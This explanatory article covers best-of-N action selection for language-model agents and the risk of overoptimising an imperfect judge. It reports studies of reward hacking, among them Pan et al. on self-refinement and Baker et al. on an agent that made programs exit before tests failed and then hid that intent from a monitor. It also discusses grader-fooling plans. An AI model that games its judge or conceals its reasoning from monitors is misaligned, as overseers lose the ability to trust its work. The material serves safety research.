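Four candidates gave most of the improvement. For K2-Horizon, eight candidates did no better than four. For Qwen3.6, going from four to eight helped only when Kimi-K3 was the judge, raising the number of successful attempts from 189 to 207 out of 356. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, the number went from 187 to 186.

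The two agents improved for different reasons. Qwen3.6 submitted fewer wrong solutions, down from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6% with eight candidates. K2-Horizon submitted wrong solutions about as often as before, in roughly 20% of attempts. Its judges helped mainly by almost eliminating the attempts that ended because it ran out of room for text, which had been 4.2% of the total.

Both agents finished in 40% to 50% fewer turns. To see why, Bhandari and colleagues compared the chosen actions with a random pick from the same candidates. The judges favoured actions that edited a file, ran a test or installed a package over actions that only read or inspected something. They also rejected repeats of commands that had just failed. The chosen actions contained longer commands, often several chained together, so part of the drop in turns comes from doing more in each turn.

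### Acting instead of looking

A preference for acting can help an agent that keeps investigating. In one task, K2-Horizon had to write a program that did the same thing as a compiled one. Without selection, it failed all four times and never wrote the required file. With selection, it had worked out the algorithm by turn 47, but six of its eight candidates still proposed more analysis. Kimi-K3 picked the one that started writing the program, and the attempt passed.

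The same preference can make an agent fail a task that it would have completed without selection. Qwen3.6 had to merge data from three sources and report conflicts under the names "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Without selection, it passed all four times. With selection, five of its eight candidates wrote a script with the correct names but did not run it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that used the names "a", "b" and "c", because that candidate also ran the script, which allowed immediate checking. Qwen3.6 then checked the report against its own wrong names, and Kimi-K3 approved the submission.

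Some of this preference probably comes from the instructions. Bhandari and colleagues told the judge to pick the action most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to favour concrete actions. *Mid-Harness* went further and told the judge to prefer actions that bring the task closer to completion over those that only produce more observations. In one case from the paper, a task's instructions contradicted their own worked example. Two candidates would have looked into the contradiction, but the 27B agent's judge scored another higher, which rewrote the program on a guess. The new program passed 11 of 12 tests, so the attempt failed.

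A hasty command wastes at most one attempt on a benchmark, but it could destroy data on a live database. Checking the disk space or the date format first takes a few seconds, so an owner who uses selection there would probably want to instruct the judge to favour inspection before any step that the agent can't undo.

### What selection costs

Comparing actions in pairs takes a lot of computation because the agent does it at every step. With eight candidates, the tournament in *Mid-Harness* makes up to 25 comparisons per action. The judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per attempt for these comparisons, compared with 7,000 for pointwise judging and 600 for listwise judging. For each comparison, it also has to read the task, the history and both actions, typically about 6,500 tokens. Leaving out the judge's reasoning cut the total tokens written by 63% but reduced the estimated price by only 21%,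 because the judge still had to read its input.

Even so, choosing actions cost less than making more attempts. The 9B agent succeeded 57.1% of the time when the trained judge chose its actions, and just as often when the agent itself picked from five finished attempts, but using the judge cost about a third as much. Three attempts with the judge choosing actions reached 66.3%, while seven ordinary attempts reached 59.2% and cost more. These cost estimates include only the tokens used during the tasks, not the 117,000 comparisons that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to train the judge.

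Selection also takes time. With eight candidates per turn, Qwen3.6 hit its eight-hour limit in 4.4% of attempts, up from 2.0% without selection, even though it took about half as many turns. Bhandari and colleagues suggest applying selection at only a few turns, which neither study tried. For the migration, those might be the turns when the agent is about to switch databases or delete something.

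## Why more candidates can give a worse choice

K2-Horizon did no better when its judges chose among eight actions than among four. Larger pools can also lead to a worse choice. Each extra plan makes the pool more likely to include a good one, but also more likely to include a bad one that the judge overrates.

### Why the top-rated plan tends to disappoint

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value disappoints on average, even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average out to zero. Let S_i be plan i's score and Q_i its true quality. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as plan b's, so averaging over the judge's errors gives

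E[S_w] ≥ E[S_b] = Q_b ≥ E[Q_w].

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their original figures, calculate that with true values 1 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its value by 0.54 on average. With true values 3 apart, the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. Plans sampled from one model are often close in quality, which is when the overestimate is largest.

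A judge is unbiased if its errors average zero among plans of the same quality, and calibrated if they average zero among plans with the same score. Selection picks plans by score, so a judge that is calibrated within each task doesn't, on average, overrate the plans it selects.

Real judges can also be too harsh or too lenient overall, which hides or exaggerates the effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), language models judged the same 1,920 programs, 16 per problem, under two prompts, one asking them to be lenient and the other strict. Whether they overrated or underrated the winners compared with test results depended on the prompt.

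### Normal errors

Suppose each score is the plan's quality plus an independent error, S = Q + E. Both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_Q² and σ_E². Among plans with score s, the average quality is

E[Q | S = s] = s · σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²),

because a high score reflects quality and luck in proportion to their variances. Let m_N be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is then

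E[S_w] = m_N · √(σ_Q² + σ_E²),

and its expected quality is the same fraction of that score. For 16 plans, m_N is about 1.77. If both variances are 1, the winner's expected score is 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 and its expected quality is 1.25, so the judge overrates it by 1.25. Both the quality and the overestimate keep growing as the agent writes more plans.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which here means halving every score. Halving removes the overestimate without changing the choice, but the correction can change the choice if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose plan B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and plan C scores 2.4 with an error variance of 3. The corrected scores are 1.0 for B and 0.6 for C, so the choice changes from C to B.

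### Errors with heavy tails

The chosen plan's quality can fall as N grows if very large scoring errors are more common than very high quality. Suppose a second judge scores 99% of plans exactly right and adds an enormous random amount to the other 1%, regardless of their quality. If any of the N plans receives such an error, one of those plans wins, and its expected quality is zero, the same as a random plan's. Otherwise the judge picks the best plan, whose expected quality is m_N. The winner's expected quality is therefore 0.99^N · m_N.

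| Number of plans | Winner's expected score with normal errors | Its expected quality with normal errors | Its expected quality with rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The judge with rare errors makes better choices among 16 plans but worse ones among 100. Its best pool size is about 23 plans. This is overoptimisation, which means selecting so strongly on an imperfect score that true quality levels off or falls.

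Heavier tails don't always cause a decline. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than a normal distribution's but still shrink exponentially, expected quality keeps rising towards a ceiling, which is 1.41 when quality and error both have variance 1.

### A rare plan that always wins

Errors unrelated to quality can at worst make selection as poor as a random pick. Selection does worse than that when the judge's largest errors fall on bad plans. Suppose 2% of migration plans use the new database's import tool, which silently drops every record containing an accented letter. The judge doesn't know about this flaw and gives such plans the top score of 1. Of the rest, half are correct and score 0.9, and half are wrong and score 0. The agent succeeds if none of its N plans uses the import tool and at least one is correct:

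success = 0.98^N − 0.49^N.

| Number of plans | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 96.5% | 87.6% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 72.4% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 27.4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 13.3% |

The agent does best when it chooses among five plans. With 36 or more, it would do better to carry out the first plan it writes. The judge has an AUROC of 0.96 and ranks a wrong plan above a correct one only when the wrong plan uses the import tool. These errors are rare, so they lower the AUROC only slightly, but a larger pool is more likely to contain such a plan, which the judge may then choose over every correct one.

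A judge that only accepts or rejects would level off at 96% here instead of falling, because the import-tool plans would tie with the correct ones.

### How far selection shifts the output

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of plans. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes plan y in one attempt and π_N(y) is the probability that best-of-N selection returns it, then

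D(π_N ‖ π) = E_{y∼π_N}[log(π_N(y) / π(y))] ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For N = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

Many papers used the right-hand side as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N is. The bound is nearly exact when every output is improbable, as with long plans. If no output has a probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, that is about 0.0005 nats.

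The bound holds for every judge, good or bad, so it doesn't limit the harm from a bad choice. Beirami and colleagues also show that the judge scores the selected output above a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16. But the judge can prefer the selected output that often even if it is no better.

A simpler limit, and a more useful one for an agent's owner, is that selection can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of N. This is because the chance that a plan appears among N samples is at most N times its chance in one attempt. With 16 samples, the import-tool plans can go from 2% to at most 32%, and they reach 28%.

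### When the bound on the loss starts to grow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used this factor of N in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to analyse how many samples to take. They compared best-of-N selection with a better planner, π*, and measured success by average true quality, on a scale from 0 to R_max. Their results depend on two quantities.

One is the judge's mean squared error on the model's ordinary output,

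ε² = E_{y∼π}[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²],

where r̂ is the score and r* is the true quality. The other is

C = E_{y∼π*}[π*(y) / π(y)],

which they call the coverage coefficient. It is not the same as pass@N. If the better planner writes only the correct plans, in the same proportions as the model does, and the model writes a correct plan with probability p, then C = 1/p. A task on which 5% of plans are correct has a C of 20.

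Once N is larger than a constant times C · log(R_max/ε), the gap in average quality between the better planner and best-of-N selection is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N.

The first term is the risk that the pool contains no good plan, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss caused by the judge's errors. Selection raises each plan's probability by at most a factor of N, so the mean squared error among selected plans is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. In the import-tool example, ε² is about 0.025, so the bound on the average error for 16 plans is 0.63. The actual average is 0.35.

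The two terms balance when N is roughly

(R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / ε)^(2/3).

Beyond that size, the guarantee gets worse. If we ignore constants and the logarithm, a judge with a tenth of the error can use about 4.6 times as many samples before this happens. The owner of a particular migration can't get a usable number from the formula, because they know neither C nor ε. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some tasks and judges the choice itself gets worse, with a loss that grows like ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any N, there are cases in which best-of-N selection loses at least about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would lose only about ε.

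In theory, however, best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method when the better planner never writes any plan much more often than the model does. This condition holds in the common case where every plan is either correct or incorrect and the better planner chooses among the correct plans in the same proportions as the model.

### Selecting pessimistically

In best-of-N selection, N determines both how widely the agent searches and how much it trusts the highest scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls the degree of caution:

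1. Sample N plans and score them.
2. Give each plan the weight max((r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0), choosing the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through N plans one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and carry out the first one accepted. If none passes, carry out one further sample.

A plan's weight is the factor by which the algorithm raises that plan's probability. The weight depends on the plan's score and β, and it stops growing once N is large enough to estimate the cutoff well.

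In the import-tool example with β = 0.4 and many samples, the cutoff is about 0.12. The import-tool plans get a weight of 2.2, which raises their share from 2% to 4.4%. Correct plans get a weight of 1.95, which raises their share from 49% to 95.6%. The success rate stays near 95.6% however many more plans the agent writes, whereas with best-of-N selection it peaks at 87.6% and then collapses.

With the best β, the loss in average quality is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the limit for any method that only samples and scores. But that β depends on C and ε, which the owner doesn't know. With β = 0.01, success in the example would fall to about 77%. The method also uses the size of the scores, not just their order, so overconfidence that leaves a best-of-N choice unchanged can change the choice this method makes.

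### Other measures of error and success

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N selection by measuring success and error differently. Block is also an author of the earlier paper.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true quality | Chance that the chosen output beats a fresh sample, with ties counting half |
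| Judge's error | Mean squared difference between score and quality | Share of pairs that the judge orders wrongly, with mistakes about ties counting half |
| Difference between the model and a better planner | C, the average ratio of their probabilities | The better planner's probability in excess of M times the model's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Not optimal in general | Optimal apart from a logarithmic factor |
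| Best-of-N with N too large | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Writing ε_pw for the pairwise error and 𝓔_M for the excess probability, Sriraman and Block show that the loss in win rate is at most a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + 𝓔_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

No method can guarantee a substantially smaller loss. As in the earlier analysis, the first term grows with N, so the agent still has to choose a suitable N.

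The two results don't contradict each other, because a small error on one measure doesn't guarantee a small error on the other. Doubling every score doesn't change how any two plans compare, so the pairwise error stays the same, but the squared error can become large. If many plans are almost equally good, tiny random errors in their scores often change their order, which makes the pairwise error large even though the squared error is negligible.

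The measures of success differ most for rare outputs of very high quality. Missing one can lower average quality a lot but barely changes the win rate. According to Sriraman and Block, the cases that Huang and colleagues used to prove best-of-N suboptimal depend on such outputs. When plans are simply correct or incorrect, the win rate is

½ + ½ · (success with selection − average success),

so the two measures agree on which method is best. An owner who cares how badly a migration fails should probably use average quality, since the win rate counts a plan that destroys the data the same as one that is only slightly worse than its rival.

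Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler form of pessimistic selection. The agent samples N plans, keeps the top 1/M of them by score, and picks one of these at random. The owner sets M in advance, so sampling more plans only makes the cutoff more precise. In the import-tool example with M = 2 and a very large pool, the top half contains the plans that use the tool (2% of the pool) and correct plans (48% of the pool), so the agent succeeds 96% of the time. With M = 50, it keeps only the import-tool plans and always fails.

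### Choosing N from known outcomes

An owner with a record of scores and true outcomes can estimate the best N directly. This is the approach of Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, who call it hedging. They replace each score with its percentile u among the model's outputs. The winner's percentile has the density N·u^(N−1), so if outputs at percentile u have average quality r(u), the expected quality of the winner is

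f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

In the import-tool example, the correct plans lie between the 49th and 98th percentiles. Setting r(u) to 1 in that range and 0 elsewhere gives 0.98^N − 0.49^N, the same formula as before. The method, HedgeTune, finds the N at which the slope of f is zero. Here that is 5.14, which rounds to 5.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, as the number of candidates grows, the expected quality of the chosen plan either moves in one direction or changes direction once. This is true if quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls beyond it, but they state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only correct plans are those with scores between the 60th and 70th percentiles and those with scores in the top 0.1%. The chosen plan is then correct 10.1% of the time with one candidate, 13.2% with two, 3.2% with ten and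 63% with a thousand, so the success rate changes direction twice. A search that stops at the first peak would settle on two candidates and miss the higher success rate with a thousand.

The same approach can tune a softer rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A λ of zero gives a random pick, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N selection. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the scores misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From around 50 samples onward, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary selection.

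Hedging requires knowing the true outcomes for a sample of outputs. An owner could get these from test migrations or from tasks with automatic tests, but the best N for those tasks may not suit a live database with different rare errors. A single N is also a compromise, because the judge is more reliable on some tasks than on others.

### Measured curves with trained judges

The clearest measurements of a rise followed by a fall in quality come from reward models, which are trained to score responses, usually from comparisons between pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its preferences, then used them to select among responses from a GPT-3 model.

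As N grew, the standard model's score rose and then fell. The curve followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, and α and β depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β, so their choices held up better in large pools. When the researchers made the planner larger instead, quality peaked at almost the same distance d.

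The formula describes a slow decline, because d grows slowly with N: d is 1.35 for 16 samples, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that value. If the peak came at 16 samples, the gain would therefore disappear at about 4,200 samples, and if it came at 1,000, at about 50 billion.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors in the judge's scores can't explain the fall in quality, since quality would then keep rising with more candidates. They attribute the fall mainly to selection reaching unusual responses that the judge saw too rarely in training. For example, a judge might learn that longer answers are better from examples where that was true, then apply the rule to answers that are far too long.

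Later experiments by Huang and colleagues also used trained reward models, with pools of up to 8,192 answers. When Phi-3-Mini, a small model, answered school mathematics questions, selecting from 8,192 answers with the weakest judge lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single attempt, while the strongest judge raised it by 13.1%. The pessimistic algorithm raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest judge and 12.4% with the strongest, so it improved on ordinary selection mainly when the judge was poor. The comparison gave the pessimistic algorithm an advantage, because the researchers picked the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for ordinary selection. Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained judges, and in some of their runs quality rose and then fell.

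### Measured curves with the planner as judge

Self-evaluation curves are much shorter, and most flatten instead of falling. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 16 attempts at coding and tool-use tasks. Coverage kept rising, but neither the selection methods nor GPT-5 as an outside judge matched an oracle. Majority voting began to level off at 8 and 16 attempts. Pairwise selection was less accurate than voting, but its gains grew faster in the larger pools, which is the opposite of what overoptimisation would produce.

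*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) varied the amount of judging. GPT-OSS-20B wrote programs and used the pairwise method of Singh and colleagues to compare them. At every pool size, accuracy levelled off as the model made more comparisons. The judging method affected where it levelled off. With 128 candidate answers to competition mathematics problems, judging random groups of four gave a peak accuracy 8 percentage points higher than the pivot tournament did.

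Like Kang and colleagues' listwise judge, some selectors in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) did worse as the pool grew, and replacing the judge with a larger model helped little. Selecting by the agent's own confidence gave the steadiest improvement. This method scored 76.7% with 16 candidates on a function-calling test and 45.2% with 8 on SWE-bench Verified.

Such declines can have causes other than overoptimisation. A longer list is harder to read, and the evaluator has to prefer a correct candidate over more alternatives. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when they picked one verified attempt from a group with four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with each flawed one separately. The paper did not test self-evaluation. Its groups also added only flawed attempts, which makes the task harder by design, whereas an agent that samples more plans usually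 gets more correct ones too.

Many language-model judges give coarse scores, which may keep the quality of the chosen plan from falling sharply as candidates are added, because a badly overrated plan can at most tie with the good plans that share the top score. Finer scoring breaks these ties, but it also lets an overrated plan score higher than all the good ones.

Current uses of self-evaluation keep candidate pools small, as with the three or five attempts in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Small pools limit the damage from rare errors but make those errors hard to detect. If one plan in a thousand is wrong but earns the top score, such a plan appears in 1.6% of pools of 16 and 12% of pools of 128.

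## Whether selection favours plans that fool the judge

In the examples so far, the plans that the judge overrated turned up by chance. A planner might also aim for them, or learn in training to produce them. In three essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent built to seek high ratings for its plans will end up looking for plans that fool whoever rates them. Other researchers disputed this at length in the comments.

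### Turner's argument

Turner imagines an AI that is meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One part, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor wants high grades and nothing else. The argument then runs:

1. The agent seeks the plan that its grader rates highest.
2. There are so many possible plans that any grader people could build will badly overrate some of them.
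3. The harder the agent searches, the more likely it is to find those plans.
4. Therefore, a capable enough agent will carry out a plan that earns a high grade, whether or not it makes diamonds.

Suppose an agent is meant to make diamonds, and its plans are graded by a group of wise people who study each one for thousands of years before writing down a number. Some possible plans would manipulate or confuse these people into writing down an enormous number. A search through every plan would select one of these over any plan that honestly makes diamonds. If the grader is instead a formula that counts the diamonds in a simulated future, the agent might pick a plan that produces diamonds only on the day of the count, or one whose results the simulation gets wrong.

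Selection can favour a plan that fools the grader even if the agent doesn't tamper with the grader. The grader can be a calculation inside the agent's own planning, and the agent selects the plan because of what it contains.

Turner calls this design grader optimization, meaning that the agent's main or only goal is a high output from the grader. An agent can use a grader without being a grader optimizer. In a clarification from December 2022, Turner gives the example of someone who considers five plans for a day with their brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun. That person wants to have fun, so a plan that only seemed fun would disappoint them. A grader optimizer would want the plan it rated as most fun, and would be satisfied with a trick that raised the rating.

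A second example shows how the difference could grow with ability. One child wants to work hard at school, and another wants to do whatever their mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans higher when they involve being near the teacher. As the second child gets better at predicting her ratings, they spend less time working and more time near the gym.

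### How far the premises hold for best-of-N selection

The first premise is only partly true of best-of-N selection. Software keeps the highest-rated of N plans, but the model writes each plan to complete the task and may not know that a judge will read it. Turner says that a person who thinks of a few plans, grades them and picks the best is not a grader optimizer.

The second premise is true of every judge examined so far. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. In self-evaluation, the actor and grader are equally capable because they are the same model. However, these estimates are for an actor that is trying to exploit the grader, which an ordinary planner is not doing.

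The third premise is the weakest here, because best-of-N selection searches very few plans. A plan of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5000 forms, and the judge reads perhaps 16 of them. Selection can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of N. If the model would write a manipulative plan once in a trillion attempts, best-of-16 would return one at most 16 times in a trillion, while a search through all plans would be certain to find it. Common flaws are much more likely to reach the judge. The import tool that silently drops records appeared in 2% of plans, so a pool of 16 can easily include one, and the judge may choose it.

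Turner also accepts that the problem varies in severity. Someone choosing among three research projects might misjudge one because of a bad mood, but that mistake is unlikely to be disastrous.

Whether selection favours plans that fool the judge depends mainly on how often the planner writes such plans. If the planner hasn't been trained to write plans this judge rates highly, the harm is limited because selection can make the misleading plans at most N times as likely. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because developers often train models on ratings by people or other models. The planner may have learned to write plans that sound thorough and confident, and the same training may have taught the judge to rate them highly.

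### A planner that tries to win approval

The limit gives much less protection once the planner is working towards a high score. Suppose the judge's comments praise short migration plans, and the planner responds by using the import tool in half of its plans instead of 2%. Best-of-4 selection would then return a plan that uses the tool 94% of the time, up from 8%.

Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a loop of this kind in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. A language model edited an essay, and the same model, with a different prompt, scored the result and suggested improvements for the next revision. Over several rounds, the model's scores kept rising while scores from human readers stalled or fell.

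Feedback in the conversation was enough to make the model fool its judge, without any training or instruction to do so. The effect was stronger with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, and stronger when the writer and the judge saw the same earlier drafts and comments. A judge that sees its own advice followed may reward that, even if the essay is no better. Both models are now old, and essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents.

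Revising to win the judge's approval can also work well, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems. The judge there could check plans against exact rules, whereas the essay judge had only a general standard of good writing. Most plans for working agents can be checked less exactly than Blocksworld plans but more exactly than essays.

Unlike feedback, training against a judge changes the planner for every later task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested such training with programming agents in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their agent, a reasoning model, had learned during training to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, could often detect the cheating from the agent's reasoning, because the agent tended to write down what it was about to do. The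 researchers then penalized the agent during training whenever GPT-4o flagged cheating. A little of this training helped, but with more of it, the agent still cheated often and no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

That experiment used a separate model as the judge, so it didn't test self-evaluation. It does show that a judge can be accurate on ordinary output and still be unreliable after the planner has trained against it.

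### Training on the selected plans

A developer may train the planner against the judge without intending to. A natural next step after selection is to save the winning plans and fine-tune the model on them, so that it writes similar plans in a single attempt. If the developer repeats this, the factor of N applies again in every round.

In the import-tool example, import-tool plans again score 1, correct plans 0.9 and the rest 0. In each round, the model writes four plans per task, the judge picks one, and the model learns to reproduce the chosen plans exactly.

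| Rounds of training | Plans that use the import tool | Correct plans | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 49.0% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 86.5% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 72.6% | 27.4% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 1.00 |

The first round works very well, so a developer who tested the model then would have good reason to continue. In later rounds, the model gets worse while its average score keeps rising. Choosing the best of four winners, each the best of four plans, is the same as choosing the best of 16, so four rounds amount to best-of-256 selection, although the judge never compares more than four plans at once.

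Real training doesn't copy the winning plans perfectly, and mixing in other data would slow the change. In self-evaluation, training also changes the judge, because the judge and the planner are the same model. Training on import-tool plans makes them more familiar to that model, and judges tend to score familiar text higher.

External checks can interrupt this process by removing winners that don't work, but they aren't always enough. Singh and colleagues trained a model that could drift towards writing empty programs, which were easy to judge but didn't solve the problem, even though tests decided which programs were correct.

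### Choosing at random among the best plans

Selecting less strongly can limit the harm from overrated plans. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed an agent that picks at random from the top share q of its candidates instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With q = 10% and 1,000 plans, it would pick one of the 100 with the highest scores. Sriraman and Block's pessimistic rule works the same way.

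The rule comes with a guarantee. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in a single attempt, so

expected harm with selection ≤ (expected harm of an ordinary plan) / q.

This holds for any kind of harm, including one that the judge knows nothing about.

Suppose 1% of plans fool the judge and get the highest scores, 9% are excellent and get the next highest, and 90% are mediocre. An excellent plan is worth 1 point to the owner, a mediocre one is worth 0.5, and one that fools the judge is worth −2.

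| Method | Fools the judge | Excellent | Mediocre | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no selection | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.52 |
| Random choice from the top half | 2% | 18% | 80% | 0.54 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 55.6% | 34.9% | 0.54 |
| Best of 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% | almost 0% | −0.90 |

The top-share figures assume a very large pool. Neither picking at random from the top tenth nor taking the best of ten can make a plan more than ten times as likely as it would be if the agent wrote only one. Picking from the top tenth gives higher-scoring plans on average, but the agent has to write and judge many more plans to find where the top tenth begins.

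Choosing at random from the top tenth also gives up most of the benefit of rare, outstanding plans. If one plan in 1,000 is excellent, the rest are mediocre and none fools the judge, picking the best of 1,000 yields an excellent plan 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice from the top tenth.

The guarantee also doesn't help much if the harm is severe. If a plan that fooled the judge lost 10 points instead of 2, the top tenth would average −0.1 points and a single plan taken without selection would average 0.44, so selection would leave the owner worse off. The limit also weakens quickly if the agent applies the rule to each action. Choosing 20 actions in a row from the top half could make a harmful sequence about a million (2^20) times as likely.

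Turner objects that quantilization requires someone to choose both the cutoff and the distribution the plans come from. If the agent drew plans uniformly from every possible sequence of actions, there might be no cutoff at which most of the remaining plans produced real diamonds. A language model provides a better distribution because most of its ordinary plans are at least sensible attempts at the task, though this may no longer be true after several rounds of training on selected plans.

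### Is it safer to consider only a few plans?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised the more general form of this problem in reply to Turner. Shah argued that considering only two or three plans adds no safety by itself, because a capable agent's plans have already gone through a great deal of selection before anyone compares them. Safety therefore depends on what that earlier process selected for.

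Shah listed some reasons a short list of plans might be safe. The plans might closely resemble ones people had tried before, but sooner or later people will want new kinds of plans. They might come from a subset known to be safe, if someone could specify that subset. The planner might have good values, though that leaves open how it got them. Or the plans might not be strongly selected for anything, which Shah took to mean that the AI wasn't very capable.

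Turner conceded part of this in reply to a related question from the researcher Wei Dai. Turner reported usually considering no more than three plans, and said that most of the work goes into producing them. But Turner still sees a large difference between an agent that may stumble on a misleading plan and one that is looking for one.

Shah's point about best-of-N selection seems right. The selection software cannot distinguish four plans from an ordinary model from four plans from a model trained to please the judge. A small N limits only the risk that selection adds to whatever risk the plans already carry.

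### Would a reflective agent see the problem coming?

Charles Foster, another commenter, pointed out that an agent searching through all plans evaluates what would happen if it carried out each one, but not what would happen if it chose plans by this method. If it did, it would expect the search to find a plan that fools its own grader, so it would use a different method. Vivek Hebbar gave a similar account, in which an agent whose evaluations only approximate what it cares about can evaluate the plan "search everything and take the highest score" and give it a low score.

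Turner welcomed this reasoning and built the third essay around it. An agent that cares about diamonds does not want to fool itself, because that would leave it with fewer diamonds. Turner described values as many separate influences on decisions, which can be imperfect and still lead to sensible choices, and did not accept Hebbar's picture of a perfect measure of value that the agent is trying to approximate.

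Wei Dai was less confident that reflection would be enough. People can reflect on their own thinking, yet they join cults and adopt destructive ideologies, sometimes after sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI that searched through more ideas than people do might find more dangerous ones. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas, and said Wei Dai's examples had made this seem more common, but maintained that making an occasional mistake is different from searching for the worst possible one.

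Best-of-N agents in their usual form get little of this protection. The owner's software sets N and picks the plan with the top score, without asking the model whether this is a sensible way to choose. If a developer did ask, the model might well recommend a smaller pool or an outside check, but it could warn only about weaknesses it can detect. A model that wrongly treats both databases as putting the day first in dates would not flag its ranking of the migration plans as unreliable.

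### Is it any easier to instil the right values?

Turner's alternative to grader optimization is to train an AI that cares about diamonds directly. Shah replied that this only moves the difficulty to training, where people might accidentally reward plans that produce pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward the thought that a plan will make pretty, transparent rocks, and end up with an AI that fills the universe with quartz. An AI with slightly wrong values pursues them as hard as a grader optimizer pursues its grade.

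Steven Byrnes made the related point that when an AI has its own understanding of "diamond", no part of it is trying to trick another. But if its understanding differs from the programmer's, the programmer will still see it finding loopholes. The conflict is then between the AI and the programmer, and it disappears only if one ignores the programmer.

Turner had two main replies. First, values don't have to be perfect. A person who loses one of the many habits that make up a liking for sweets still likes sweets, whereas a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin an exhaustive search. Second, grader optimization adds a separate difficulty. Even if the grader cared about diamonds and the actor did exactly what its designers intended, the actor would still be aiming for high grades. Shah doubted that this adds much difficulty, since the tools needed to instil the right values would also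 help to build a good grader.

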